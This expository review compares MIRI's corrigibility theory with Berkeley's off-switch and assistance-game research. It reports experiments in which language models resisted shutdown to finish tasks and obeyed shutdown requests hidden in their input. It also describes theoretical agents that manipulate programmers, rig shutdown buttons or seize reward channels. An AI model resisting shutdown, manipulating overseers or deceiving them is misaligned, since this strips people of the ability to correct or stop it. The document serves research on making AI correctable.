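Here N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant below 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long run the first two times. In the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent would do best by alternating, but it cannot tell which run it is in. Thornley and colleagues proved that its best policy is therefore to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can in a run of that length.

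They measured neutrality and usefulness. *Neutrality* is how random the agent's choice of length is. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even chance, about 0.72 for an 80 to 20 split, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

Researchers trained and tested the first agents in the same grid, so the scores don't measure how the agents would behave in new situations. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in grids they had not seen. A later version of the paper added two language models, which answered multiple-choice questions about tasks such as writing a policy memo. The test questions covered kinds of task that were absent from training.

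| Agent and test | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, same grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| PPO network, new grids | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C network, new grids | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, new tasks | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new tasks | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

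The networks trained with DReST were more useful than the ordinary networks in new grids, although they had done worse in the training grids. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this result. They suggest that random choice keeps a network from fitting its training grids too closely. The usefulness score does not penalize an agent for coins it misses by choosing a short run, so it leaves out the loss that Thorstad objected to.

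Designers must also know m, the most an agent could achieve in a run of each length, to use the formula, and they will rarely know it for real work. Thornley and colleagues found that a rough estimate may be enough. When they left out the division by m, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length offered ten times as much as the other.

High neutrality in these tests means only that the agent does what the reward trained it to do. The theory also requires that an agent that chooses randomly between lengths will not accept a lower score to change the chance of shutdown. The two language models faced this choice in questions unlike any in their training. In one, a model drafting a speech has a 60 percent chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40 percent chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can lower the chance of an early shutdown to 30 percent, but the work this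 takes lowers both scores by one point. The expected score rises from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximised its expected score would do the work. A neutral model would not, because it would score one point less whether shutdown came early or late.

Before training, Qwen3-8B assigned an average probability of 0.62 to paying, and Llama-3.1-8B assigned 0.42. DReST lowered these figures to 0.30 and 0.23, and paying was then almost never the more likely choice. Training therefore changed the models' answers to a new kind of question, but Thornley's theorem implies that a neutral agent never pays. The models passed the first test almost perfectly, so either they fail one of the theorem's other conditions or their lack of preference between lengths doesn't extend to choices that involve chance. Llama also overgeneralized from its training and was reluctant to influence the timing of shutdown even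 when doing so would have improved its score for both lengths.

An earlier experiment gave a smaller Llama model questions in which it could influence a human overseer and so probably run for longer. Training with DReST reduced how often it chose to influence the overseer from 91 to 47 percent. All these models chose between written options and did not carry out the tasks. Thornley hopes that neutrality will be easier to instil reliably than good goals, because developers can easily observe how long a run lasts. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

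### Language models that receive a shutdown order

The best-known shutdown test on commercial models is *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told each model partway through that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when it was told to put shutdown above every other instruction.

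Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure that counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7 percent of runs with the original instructions and in 84 percent when the researchers warned it that it must allow a shutdown. When they also told it that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still always complied when they told it that a newer model would replace it. The clearer instructions also worked every time for o3 and o4-mini.

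The DeepMind researchers concluded that the models had been unsure which instruction mattered more, and that the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive. A reader of their write-up objected that a model which resists shutdown in order to finish its task is reasoning as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. One of the researchers replied that wanting to finish the task, combined with a tendency to follow instructions, explains the results without any general drive to survive. The coffee robot also resists shutdown only to finish its task, so showing that a model has no drive to survive doesn't answer the coffee argument. But the tests do show that a sentence or two of instruction can outweigh the incentive to resist shutdown in these models.

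In a larger test from October 2026, reported in *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues inserted shutdown requests into records of ordinary programming work and asked seven newer models to respond. The 63,000 tests drew on two sets of benchmark tasks and one set of real developers' sessions. The models could ask for a check of each request's digital signature to find out whether the request came from the authorised operator.

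Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one benchmark, 3.6 percent on the other and 1.4 percent in the developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate for a single model, 11.7 percent on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent in all three settings. Without the signature check, failures were more common in twelve of fourteen comparisons. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate rose from 11.7 to 47.5 percent and Fable 5's from 0 to 23 percent.

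Readiness to stop could also lead a model to obey unauthorised shutdown requests. When Biyani and colleagues hid such requests in the data that the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none.

These tests cover the first of the five desiderata, obeying the order, but not the second or third. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score by manipulating its operator into never ordering a shutdown. The models may also have recognised that the benchmark was a test, since other language models judged the transcripts very likely to be evaluations. The developers' sessions were harder to recognise as tests.

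The shutdown results neither confirm nor refute either set of theorems. The 2015 agent has an explicit utility function, and the Berkeley robot has an explicit prior over what the human values. The developers of these language models gave them neither, and the tests did not measure anything that could stand in for either. A model that continues after a shutdown request might value the unfinished task more than obedience, as the warehouse robot did when its reward for shutdown was too low. It might instead be trying to do what its operator wants but doubt that the request is genuine, like Neth's robot in the hotel example.

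On Terminal-Bench 2, 39 percent of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious and 22 percent gave priority to the task. Biyani and colleagues caution that these stated reasons do not establish a model's real motive.

The effect of the signature check is consistent with the Berkeley account, in which a more reliable signal gives the robot more reason to defer, but also with a fixed rule to obey only authenticated orders. In the developers' sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the check had confirmed the request. These failures don't settle which account is right either, because the model might simply have been disposed to finish the task, or it might have estimated that the operator would be better off if it did. The DReST questions gave every score and probability, so the researchers could calculate what a score-maximiser would choose and compare it with the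 model's answer. That calculation isn't possible for the shutdown tests, because they did not specify what finishing the task was worth to anyone.

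## What each tradition counts as progress

Researchers in both traditions prove theorems about very small models, but they disagree about what the theorems should achieve. MIRI's researchers look for a design that people can still correct after the designers have made a mistake. The Berkeley group looks for a model it can solve, so that it can calculate when a robot defers and how much that deference is worth to the human.

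### What MIRI asks of a solution

MIRI wanted theory to come before engineering. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that good behavior in tests is not enough reason to trust a smarter-than-human system. They say its designers should also understand exactly what problem they want it to solve and why it will solve it.

Soares and Fallenstein use chess as an example. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while a position on the chessboard doesn't determine the next move. In 1950, Claude Shannon described chess as a tree of possible moves that a program can search. Building the whole tree is infeasible, but Soares and Fallenstein think it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut without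 the idea of the tree. They wanted a similar foundation for systems that accept correction.

In MIRI's view, a correctable agent should have no incentive to resist correction, which is a stronger requirement than being unable to resist. For example, MIRI would accept a robot in a locked room only if it had no reason to leave, however strong the lock, because a system more intelligent than its designers might find a way out that they had missed.

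The property must also hold when the designers make mistakes. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues), MIRI's 2016 research agenda, distinguishes *value specification*, giving a system the right goal, from *error tolerance*, avoiding harm when the goal is slightly wrong. MIRI's earlier agenda had placed corrigibility under error tolerance. By that standard, corrigibility fails at its main purpose if people can correct a robot only when its designers chose the right goal.

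Taylor and colleagues also reject any solution that depends on the system's ignorance of a fact it could discover, or on its failure to think of a particular strategy. They have very strong guarantees in mind, such as that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. But they consider a method unsatisfactory if it would be prohibitively expensive in practice.

They set three conditions for a system whose goal people can switch. The system should have no incentive to cause or prevent the switch, an incentive to keep itself switchable, and reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the switching mechanism. The condition on beliefs is not among the five desiderata of 2015. It seems to count against utility indifference, under which the agent acts as if nobody will press the button.

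### What MIRI learns from designs that fail

Soares and colleagues wrote that failure to produce corrigible agents seemed "sufficient reason to give up on a project, approach, or methodology". Yet they spent most of their paper on utility functions that fail, and expected these to fail in "enlightening ways". A design that nobody should build can still be worth studying. For example, the agent that built an arm to press its own button after bad news showed that the problem was treating an action as evidence. Taylor's causal version of indifference removed that problem.

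MIRI later drew a much broader conclusion from these failures. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 essay, reprints material MIRI wrote to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI says it held workshops on the shutdown problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and that nobody came up with a really good idea. In an earlier draft, MIRI wrote that the intuitions it gained from this work were the real reason it was strongly confident that the problem is hard.

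MIRI argues that if there were a natural design for an AI that lets people fix their mistakes, a simple version of it should appear in toy models. It thinks the added complications of the real world won't make the problem easier. It also concedes that the search was far from exhaustive and that the world has put much less effort into this problem than into string theory.

A few workshops are weak evidence that no good design exists, and later work also casts doubt on the claim about complications. Holtman made the model more realistic by moving the agent's reward function inside the simulated world, and found that this helped the agent protect its own shutdown behaviour. The difficulty remains, though, because Holtman's proofs cover only non-hostile worlds and the other designs that meet the desiderata have their own restrictive conditions.

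Readers of the essay questioned the models themselves. One argued that MIRI had assumed an agent with separate beliefs and goals that maximises expected utility, and that this assumption might be what makes the problem so hard. He pointed out that evolution has optimised animals for a very long time, yet they don't behave like this, partly because computation uses energy. Another reader replied that the theorems behind expected utility are the best available for modelling rational agents, and compared them to Newton's theory of gravity, which is useful but incomplete. The critic compared them instead to the classical theory of radiation from hot objects, which worked in some ranges and gave absurd answers in others.

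Soares and colleagues suggested in 2015 that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. The failure of their designs could therefore mean that corrigibility is hard for any capable agent, or only that it is hard for utility maximisers. Thornley's proposal for agents with incomplete preferences is one attempt to find out which is right.

### How the Berkeley group makes progress

Earlier debate about whether an AI would resist being switched off had relied mostly on informal arguments. At the start of the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead proposed to define a decision problem for the robot, solve it, and vary its structure and parameters to see how the robot's behaviour changes.

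The paper begins with a rational human and an uncertain robot, then makes the robot certain, then lets the human make mistakes, and finally adds a designer who doesn't know which customer will use the robot. Each change produces a formula or a curve. Some of the results are unfavourable, such as the finding that extra uncertainty makes a robot easier to correct but less useful.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also listed complications for others to add, including more actions for the robot, a second human, and a human who is unsure what the robot is planning. Much of the later literature follows this list. Wängberg and colleagues generalised the pattern of human error, Milli and colleagues studied repeated orders, and Garber and colleagues gave each player information that the other lacked. Under the Berkeley standard, finding where the original theorem stops holding is as much a contribution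 as extending it.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he sees assistance games as an analytical tool. The mathematics of AI normally takes the objective as given. An assistance game instead includes a person who can communicate with the system, so researchers can study how she conveys what she wants and what goes wrong when, for instance, she is still learning her own preferences. The model also assumes from the start that she will continue to oversee the system.

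Russell has a more ambitious aim. In *Human Compatible*, he describes the kind of theorem he would eventually like to prove: that a machine with specified components, in a specified kind of environment, will very probably behave almost as well for humans as any machine with the same capabilities could. The theorem should hold however intelligent the components become. MIRI also requires a solution to work for far more capable systems, but its desiderata define success as people still being able to intervene, whereas Russell would measure success by the value people receive.

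The two standards can fit into one project. MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a grant proposal with Russell as principal investigator, proposed building a formal framework, proving when corrigible behaviour is possible or impossible, and then writing simple software to demonstrate safe and dangerous agents. The applicants would have counted an impossibility proof as a result. They also planned to test whether an agent that maximises a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is would be corrigible, which is the idea behind the off-switch game.

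### Learning to play an assistance game

A solved model is of limited use if nobody can compute the solution in larger cases. The original paper on assistance games reduced the problem to planning by a single coordinator, but the coordinator must choose a complete policy for both players. Even a game with one move each has 5^15 (about 30 billion) pairs of policies if there are ten possible preferences and each player has five actions.

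*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. In each round of the game, the human sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. Her preference may change from round to round.

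They measure success by *assistance regret*, which compares the players' total reward with a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. The fraction in their theorems is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. If the best pair would have earned 800 over 1,000 rounds, the benchmark is about 506, and players who earn 480 have a regret of about 26.

Their method treats the assistant's policy as a list with one response for each human action. A human who knows the list chooses the action whose response suits her best. Adding a response to a long list helps her no more than adding it to a short one, and computer scientists have good approximate methods for problems with such diminishing returns. To coordinate, the human's algorithm plans for both players and rarely changes its plan, while the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly when the plan changes.

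With these algorithms, the average regret per round approaches zero or falls below it. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the upper limit on average regret halves each time the number of rounds increases sixteenfold. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the human signal a new plan, a fourfold increase is enough to halve it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 63 percent unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

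This is clear progress by the Berkeley standard, because it replaces an assumed agreement between the players with a procedure for reaching one. But the human has to follow an algorithm too, and real people may not do so. The assistant also observes the true reward after every round, which the robot in the off-switch game cannot do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open what happens when the assistant has private information of its own.

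The guarantee concerns total reward, so it is much weaker than the one Taylor and colleagues wanted. Suppose an ordinary round is worth about 1 and a catastrophe −1,000,000. Fitting the model means rescaling these values so that a catastrophe is worth 0 and every ordinary round almost exactly 1. If the best policies avoid all catastrophes, players could meet the 63 percent benchmark even with a catastrophe in about 37 percent of rounds. The algorithms might do far better, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

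Russell and MIRI's Patrick LaVictoire pointed out in their joint proposal that a reward channel is part of the physical world, so an agent might seize it, give itself the maximum reward and defend the channel against interference. The assistant in the 2026 model cannot do this because it can only respond to the human.

### What the toy models stand for

Neither group meant its model literally. Soares and colleagues did not expect anyone to fit real agents with their shutdown button, and they thought the eventual theory of corrigible reasoning would probably look nothing like their framework of two combined utility functions. They did expect the difficulty to persist, because an intelligent agent would still have a default incentive to deceive its programmers once it recognised that their goals differed from its own.

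Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the off-switch game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Researchers use the Prisoner's Dilemma to study many situations that don't involve prisoners. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly meant the off-switch game to represent cases with many people and machines, long interactions, deception or even physical force. They expected its main lesson, that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions, to generalise to these cases.

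MIRI therefore hoped to learn from its model what would remain hard, and the Berkeley group hoped to learn what would continue to work. Either inference can fail because of something the model leaves out. The omission may create the difficulty, as Holtman argued about the placement of the reward function. It may also make the success possible, as Garber and colleagues showed when they gave the robot private information and it began to bypass a rational human.

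In the 2025 essay, MIRI says it wishes it had called the shutdown problem something like the "preference-learning problem". The button was meant to represent any yes-or-no answer that people might give an AI about what it should want. The AI should take in the answer without removing the mechanism that lets it learn, manipulating people into easy answers, or working out where its learning will end and then ignoring their objections. Described this way, the problem is much closer to an assistance game than it appears in the 2015 paper.

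### Whether a rule for learning values is an advance

Russell compared a rule for learning values to an algorithm for finding square roots. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, he also objected to the claim that such a rule merely moves the problem up a level. He argued that every algorithm replaces the task of finding an answer with the task of finding a procedure, so by that standard computer science has never made any progress.

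The comparison works because a square root has an exact definition that doesn't depend on the algorithm. To find the square root of 2, one can start with 1 and repeatedly replace the current guess x with the average of x and 2/x, which gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.4142. Anyone can check the result by squaring it, but a learned utility function has no similar check. Christiano's example of Harriet's cheap hotel bookings also lacks one, since two accounts of what she values can predict her behaviour equally well.

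Yudkowsky accepted that learning values is progress towards a sovereign, an AI that would not need correction. But he didn't think a correct rule would necessarily fit into twenty lines of code, even if it is simpler than human values. He also claimed, as a challenge and without proof, that any rule stated in English would be either too vague to mean anything or one he could show to be deadly.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that even a perfect rule would make no progress on shutdown, because the resulting system would not let people edit the rule. He and Russell were measuring progress towards different aims. A learning rule helps if the aim is to give a machine good goals, since it can replace an impossible specification with a merely difficult one. But the rule alone does nothing to keep the machine correctable when the rule is wrong. Yudkowsky allowed that a machine might plausibly learn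 corrigibility itself by such a method, but Russell had not proposed this.

Christiano suggested that a critic of the Berkeley work might regard CIRL as a restatement of the alignment problem, useful for explaining it to AI researchers without talking about killer robots. CIRL should then be judged against other statements of the problem, not against proposed solutions. Christiano was not sure that Yudkowsky held this view, and pointed out that a system could play an assistance game without explicitly representing its uncertainty about the reward.

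This fits Hadfield-Menell's description of assistance games as an analytical tool. The topics listed for the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* also include how CIRL helps to clarify alignment. But the off-switch paper goes further and makes a claim about a method, concluding that appropriate uncertainty about objectives leads to safer designs. AssistanceZero and the 2026 learning algorithms also go beyond restating the problem, because they give engineers a way to build an assistant, though neither shows that people could correct it if the model were wrong.

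### Each standard applied to the other side's result

The table compares the utility-indifference design of 2015 with the off-switch theorem for a rational human.

| Test | Utility indifference | Off-switch theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent have no incentive to interfere with the button? | No, it gains by rigging the button to bad news | Yes, if the model is correct |
| Does it obey a press when its goal is badly wrong? | Yes | Not necessarily |
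| Does its reason to accept shutdown survive once it knows all it can? | Yes | No, at best it is indifferent |
| Does the model explain why the human presses? | No | Yes |
| Does it measure what a shutdown is worth to her? | No | Yes |

The off-switch theorem meets MIRI's demand for an agent with no incentive to resist. The robot needs no restraint, because waiting gives it the best expected result. But it waits because it doesn't yet know what the plan is worth, and Taylor and colleagues reject solutions that rely on an agent not knowing something it could find out. In Russell's hotel example, the robot gains 8 by asking Harriet when the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60. Once it has narrowed the range to between 20 and 30, it gains nothing by asking, and it loses 2.5 if she mistakenly refuses one good hotel in ten.

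Taylor and colleagues made this criticism of value learning in general. A robot that believes only its operators know the right goal may treat them very carefully, but its caution only counteracts the harmful incentives, which return once it becomes "confidently wrong". A supporter of the Berkeley approach can answer that a robot that is confidently right should book the hotel. Under MIRI's standard, being right does not count in the robot's favor. A self-driving car that kept a toddler from the off switch would also fail that standard, although the child is safer that way.

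By the Berkeley standard, the 2015 paper's main omission is a model of how the programmers decide whether to press the shutdown button. Suppose the warehouse robot's honest work scores 100 under U_N, its utility function for normal work. Pressing the button is a serious mistake if that work is really worth 100 to the programmers, but the right decision if it is worth −50 to them. The paper's model does not distinguish these cases, because it includes the probability of a press but not the programmers' reasons for it. Soares and colleagues wanted the button to work in both cases, but their model cannot show whether a working button leaves people better off.

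This matters even when an agent obeys perfectly. Carey and Everitt had to add the human's utility to their model to show that their manipulative but obedient agent left her worse off. Holtman later found that a list of desiderata can also leave something out.

The Berkeley standard has the opposite weakness. A robot's expected score comes from the same model that guides its actions, so an error in the model doesn't lower the score. Carey's robot with the sign error expected at least 2 from the risky action whether the human would gain 2 or lose 50. Researchers can see the error only because they wrote down the true reward beside the robot's mistaken one. These calculations can show how much damage an error does, but only if somebody has already thought of that error.

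## How far the two groups answered each other, and why so seldom

MIRI and Russell's group engaged with each other directly in 2016 and 2017. Hadfield-Menell presented the off-switch game at MIRI's offices, each group cited the other's founding paper, and MIRI funded a critical reply. Direct engagement then seems to have almost stopped until October 2022, when Scott Alexander published comments from Russell and Yudkowsky on his blog.

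### What each group cited and passed over

The table compares the four papers in which one group had the best opportunity to discuss the other.

| Paper | What it cites from the other group | What it passes over |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues, 2015 | Nothing, since the Berkeley papers did not exist yet | Earlier work on agents that learn their goals |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | The CIRL paper and articles by Russell | The off-switch game, which was not yet published |
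| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | "Corrigibility", and a paper on interrupting agents that Armstrong co-wrote | The 2015 argument against goal uncertainty, the proved failures of indifference, and MIRI's comments on CIRL |
| Carey, 2017 | The off-switch paper and the study of obedience by Milli and colleagues | The original CIRL paper |

Soares and colleagues dismissed goal uncertainty in two short paragraphs. They did not attribute the idea to anyone, and none of their eight references concerns it. They could have cited Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper on agents that learn an uncertain utility function, which the Berkeley group later credited. MIRI was therefore judging the general idea, before Russell's group had published its version.

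MIRI first commented on that version in 2016, the year the CIRL paper appeared. Taylor and colleagues cited the paper and granted that a system uncertain of its goal might treat its operators very carefully. They also derived the two halves of their agenda from problems that Russell had named in 2014: an objective may fail to match human values, and a capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources.

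They also repaired the drug example from 2015. The original agent had the fixed goal of satisfying people and only had to find out which drugs did so. In the new version, a system that learns values starts with a slightly faulty setup and becomes confident that people value the feeling of pleasure for its own sake. It then gathers resources to put as many people as possible on opiates. This tests the Berkeley proposal much more fairly, because the agent begins unsure of the goal itself. But the whole comment is only two paragraphs long and contains no mathematics.

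### How the Berkeley group read "Corrigibility"

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their model was similar in spirit to the shutdown problem. They reported MIRI's result twice. In the introduction, they wrote that the robot can at best be made indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In their review of related work, they wrote that Soares and colleagues had shown that indifference is one way to create corrigible agents.

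The second statement omits half of the 2015 paper. Soares and colleagues also proved that the indifferent agent will not accept even a tiny loss to keep its shutdown machinery working, and that it gains by arranging for the button to be pressed when there is bad news. Their abstract reports that no proposal met all their conditions. Someone who read only the Berkeley account would think that MIRI had found a working solution with a rather weak incentive.

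The Berkeley authors also did not mention that the paper they built on had rejected their central idea. They had a good answer, since the drug example does not describe their robot. If they had given it, the two groups might have gone on to discuss in print that year the harder question of a badly built learner.

The translation between the two models also left out the agent's influence over whether the switch is pressed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated the shutdown problem as "essentially analogous" to a game in which the human presses the switch at random, and called the remaining differences superficial. In that game, a robot that waits faces a fixed chance of a press. In the 2015 model, the agent's first action can raise or lower that chance by any amount, so the warehouse robot could gain from a misleading report or a staged accident. The Berkeley robot can bypass the switch or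 turn itself off, but it has no action that corresponds to manipulating the programmers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to study later whether a robot would manipulate the human as a source of information, and expected that their approach would avoid any incentive to mislead her.

### How MIRI's side read the deference theorems

Carey's 2017 reply is the most direct answer either side published. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supported the research, and Carey thanks Soares for comments on a draft. MIRI announced the paper on its blog that August and described Carey as one of its assistant research fellows.

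Carey stated the theorems fairly and agreed that they hold if the designers make no errors in the prior or the reward function. But he read Hadfield-Menell and colleagues as claiming an incentive towards corrigibility "as described by Soares et al.", and judged the designs by that standard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had claimed less in the off-switch paper, because they used "corrigibility" more narrowly.

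MIRI's announcement went further than Carey, describing four scenarios in which CIRL violates the four conditions for corrigibility. In several of them the robot is a modified design, with a hard-coded shutdown or a special reward for stopping, and one violation arises only because of such a reward. The announcement's opening summary also left out Carey's closing judgement that a safer system could probably be described within the CIRL framework. Each institution's short account of the other's work was less favourable, or less complete, than a reader of the full paper would expect.

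Russell's group does not seem to have published a direct reply to Carey. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a follow-up, says the objection did not lead people to give up on the framework.

Yudkowsky's entry on fully updated deference also dates from this period. Alexander introduced it as MIRI's response to CHAI, but it seems to have been a by-product of MIRI's own search for a solution, and to have later proved relevant to Berkeley's. According to a footnote, the problem first came up during the analysis of a shutdown design that somebody had suggested as an alternative to utility indifference. The entry mentions inverse reinforcement learning only briefly.

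Five years later, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Russell wrote that he found it hard to respond coherently because MIRI's argument seemed to misunderstand the proposal. He had reason to complain about the example, since both Alexander's version and Yudkowsky's entry use a short list of possible goals that excludes the true one. His complaint is less convincing when applied to MIRI's argument in general. Taylor and colleagues had described the case for deference accurately in 2016, and Yudkowsky's entry sets out the conditions under which an uncertain agent does best by shutting down. Yudkowsky claimed that every prior anybody knows how to write has the same defect as the short list, only less visibly. One can doubt this claim without thinking that he misunderstood Russell's proposal.

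The format made it harder for Russell and Yudkowsky to answer each other. Russell was commenting on a draft in which Alexander explained Yudkowsky's views, and Alexander relayed each man's answers to the other. He offered to publish anything further that either of them sent.

### Contact outside the papers

The two groups had plenty of opportunities to talk. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran a series of talks and workshops at MIRI's Berkeley offices from 27 May to 17 June 2016. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* gives the aim as starting conversations between people who favoured different approaches. Russell and Jessica Taylor of MIRI both spoke. MIRI (2016) also lists a talk by Paul Christiano, who was then at UC Berkeley but not in Russell's group. Taylor and her co-authors thank Christiano for many of the initial ideas in their agenda.

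Hadfield-Menell gave his talk on 8 June, about five months before the off-switch paper appeared. His slides, *The Off Switch*, list Dragan, Abbeel and Russell as collaborators and describe the goal as incentive schemes for artificial agents "with provable guarantees about the ability to shutdown the system". That could also describe MIRI's own project, and MIRI's researchers had the chance to question him about it while the paper was unfinished.

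The two groups had other links. Russell was principal investigator on the joint proposal with MIRI's Patrick LaVictoire to study corrigibility. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote MIRI's 2016 agenda, later worked at CHAI. The Open Philanthropy Project and the Future of Life Institute, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thank for funding, also gave money to MIRI. Hadfield-Menell was still describing the influence of "Corrigibility" in 2021, when Filan interviewed him about the off-switch game and his other work on assistance games.

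So distance and ignorance can't explain the silence after 2017. Researchers within an institution also disagreed with each other. After the 2022 exchange, one of Russell's doctoral students at CHAI wrote, in a personal capacity, that another student's informal survey of colleagues had found two-thirds of respondents closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Russell's. The survey is weak evidence, and its sample size was not reported. But the student who reported it also agreed with most of MIRI's objections, and had chosen to work on other things partly because of them.

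### What "corrigible" meant to each of them

Some of the confusion comes from different uses of the word "corrigibility". Soares and colleagues used it for a whole set of dispositions, including building only corrigible successors, while "The Off-Switch Game" used it only for letting people turn the agent off. Holtman calls an agent corrigible if it doesn't resist when authorised people change the goals and constraints it started with.

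The claim that MIRI had found a way to create corrigible agents was reasonable under the off-switch paper's definition, because the indifferent agent shuts down when somebody presses the button and won't spend resources to prevent the press. The claim is false under the 2015 definition, because that agent has no incentive to ensure that the machines it builds can be stopped. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* can call CIRL provably corrigible in the off-switch game because of the same ambiguity, although nobody had proved most of what MIRI meant by the word.

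Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who took his doctorate at CHAI, separates MIRI's sense of "corrigibility" from a broader one that he associates with Christiano. Discussions of the broader sense rarely emphasise shutdown. They focus on whether the system keeps behaving helpfully towards the people it works for, for example by accepting many kinds of correction, learning what they prefer and handing over resources when they ask. Shah argues that much of this behaviour follows when the human knows something the agent doesn't, even though the agent is still maximising expected utility. He takes that as some evidence against the view that corrigibility is unnatural for a capable planner, but he does not say that an assistance game makes an agent corrigible.

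His example is a parent with a small child. The parent is far more capable, but when the child cries, the parent stops doing whatever was hurting it. A critic replied that the parent has only learned a new fact and has kept the same goals. Parents also overrule children when they think they know better, and a much more intelligent AI would probably think so more often. The critic wanted corrigibility to cover cases where the AI's goals have gone wrong and it would not want to be corrected.

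The two groups disagreed less about shutdown than one might expect. Shah thinks that most agents in assistance games would fail a strict shutdown test even at an early stage, and finds it plausible that this form of corrigibility is especially hard to reconcile with goal-directed behaviour. Harriet's gardening robot, for example, might ask her about the layout, change its plans after her answers and return unspent money, all of which count as corrigible in the broader sense. It would still fail MIRI's basic test if it guarded its off switch for the month it needs to watch her.

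The difference in meaning explains some careless sentences, but it probably did not keep the groups apart. The abstract of Hadfield-Menell's talk, in MIRI's *CSRBAI talks on preference specification* (2016), defines a corrigible agent as one that accepts or assists outside correction of its objectives, which is very close to MIRI's own wording. It adds that, at a minimum, the programmers should be able to turn the agent off. His group evidently knew the broad meaning and chose to study this minimum requirement.

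### Why there were so few replies

The same student at CHAI thought that people in this debate often talked past each other, and attributed this to differences in research taste, basic concepts and expectations about deep learning. This is one insider's account, and the other explanations below are conjectures from the written record.

Perhaps the two groups were working on different problems. Russell's group asked when a robot should defer while it is still learning its goal, and MIRI asked how an agent could stay correctable after its designers had given it the wrong goal. Consistent with this, MIRI scheduled the off-switch talk in the week on preference specification but treated corrigibility in its research agenda as a matter of tolerating errors. Carey likewise wanted a button that works as a last resort, after the system has refused a suggestion.

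But the Berkeley researchers saw their work as an alternative formulation of MIRI's problem. They opened their paper with Alan Turing's suggestion in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and they wanted to know how hard it would be to switch off a misbehaving agent. If the two problems are different, MIRI had reason to explain the difference in detail, as Carey did, and Berkeley had reason to answer.

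Venues and audiences may have mattered more after 2017. The deference theorems appeared at large academic conferences, while Yudkowsky wrote his main objection for an explanatory website, and an academic computer scientist gains little by responding to such a site. But the original "Corrigibility" was a workshop paper at an academic conference, and the Berkeley group read and cited it. Carey, by then at the research organisation Ought, also presented a critique at a 2018 academic conference on AI, ethics and society. That critique went unanswered, so publishing in an academic venue was not enough to get a response.

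A simpler possibility is that few people were left to reply. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private, and it later turned from technical work to campaigning. The CHAI student estimated that fewer than half of the centre's researchers worked specifically on the safety of very advanced AI, and that about a quarter of those, or fewer than one in eight of all the researchers, worked on CIRL. These are rough guesses from 2022. However, Russell's group kept publishing about deference, including the paper by Garber and colleagues.

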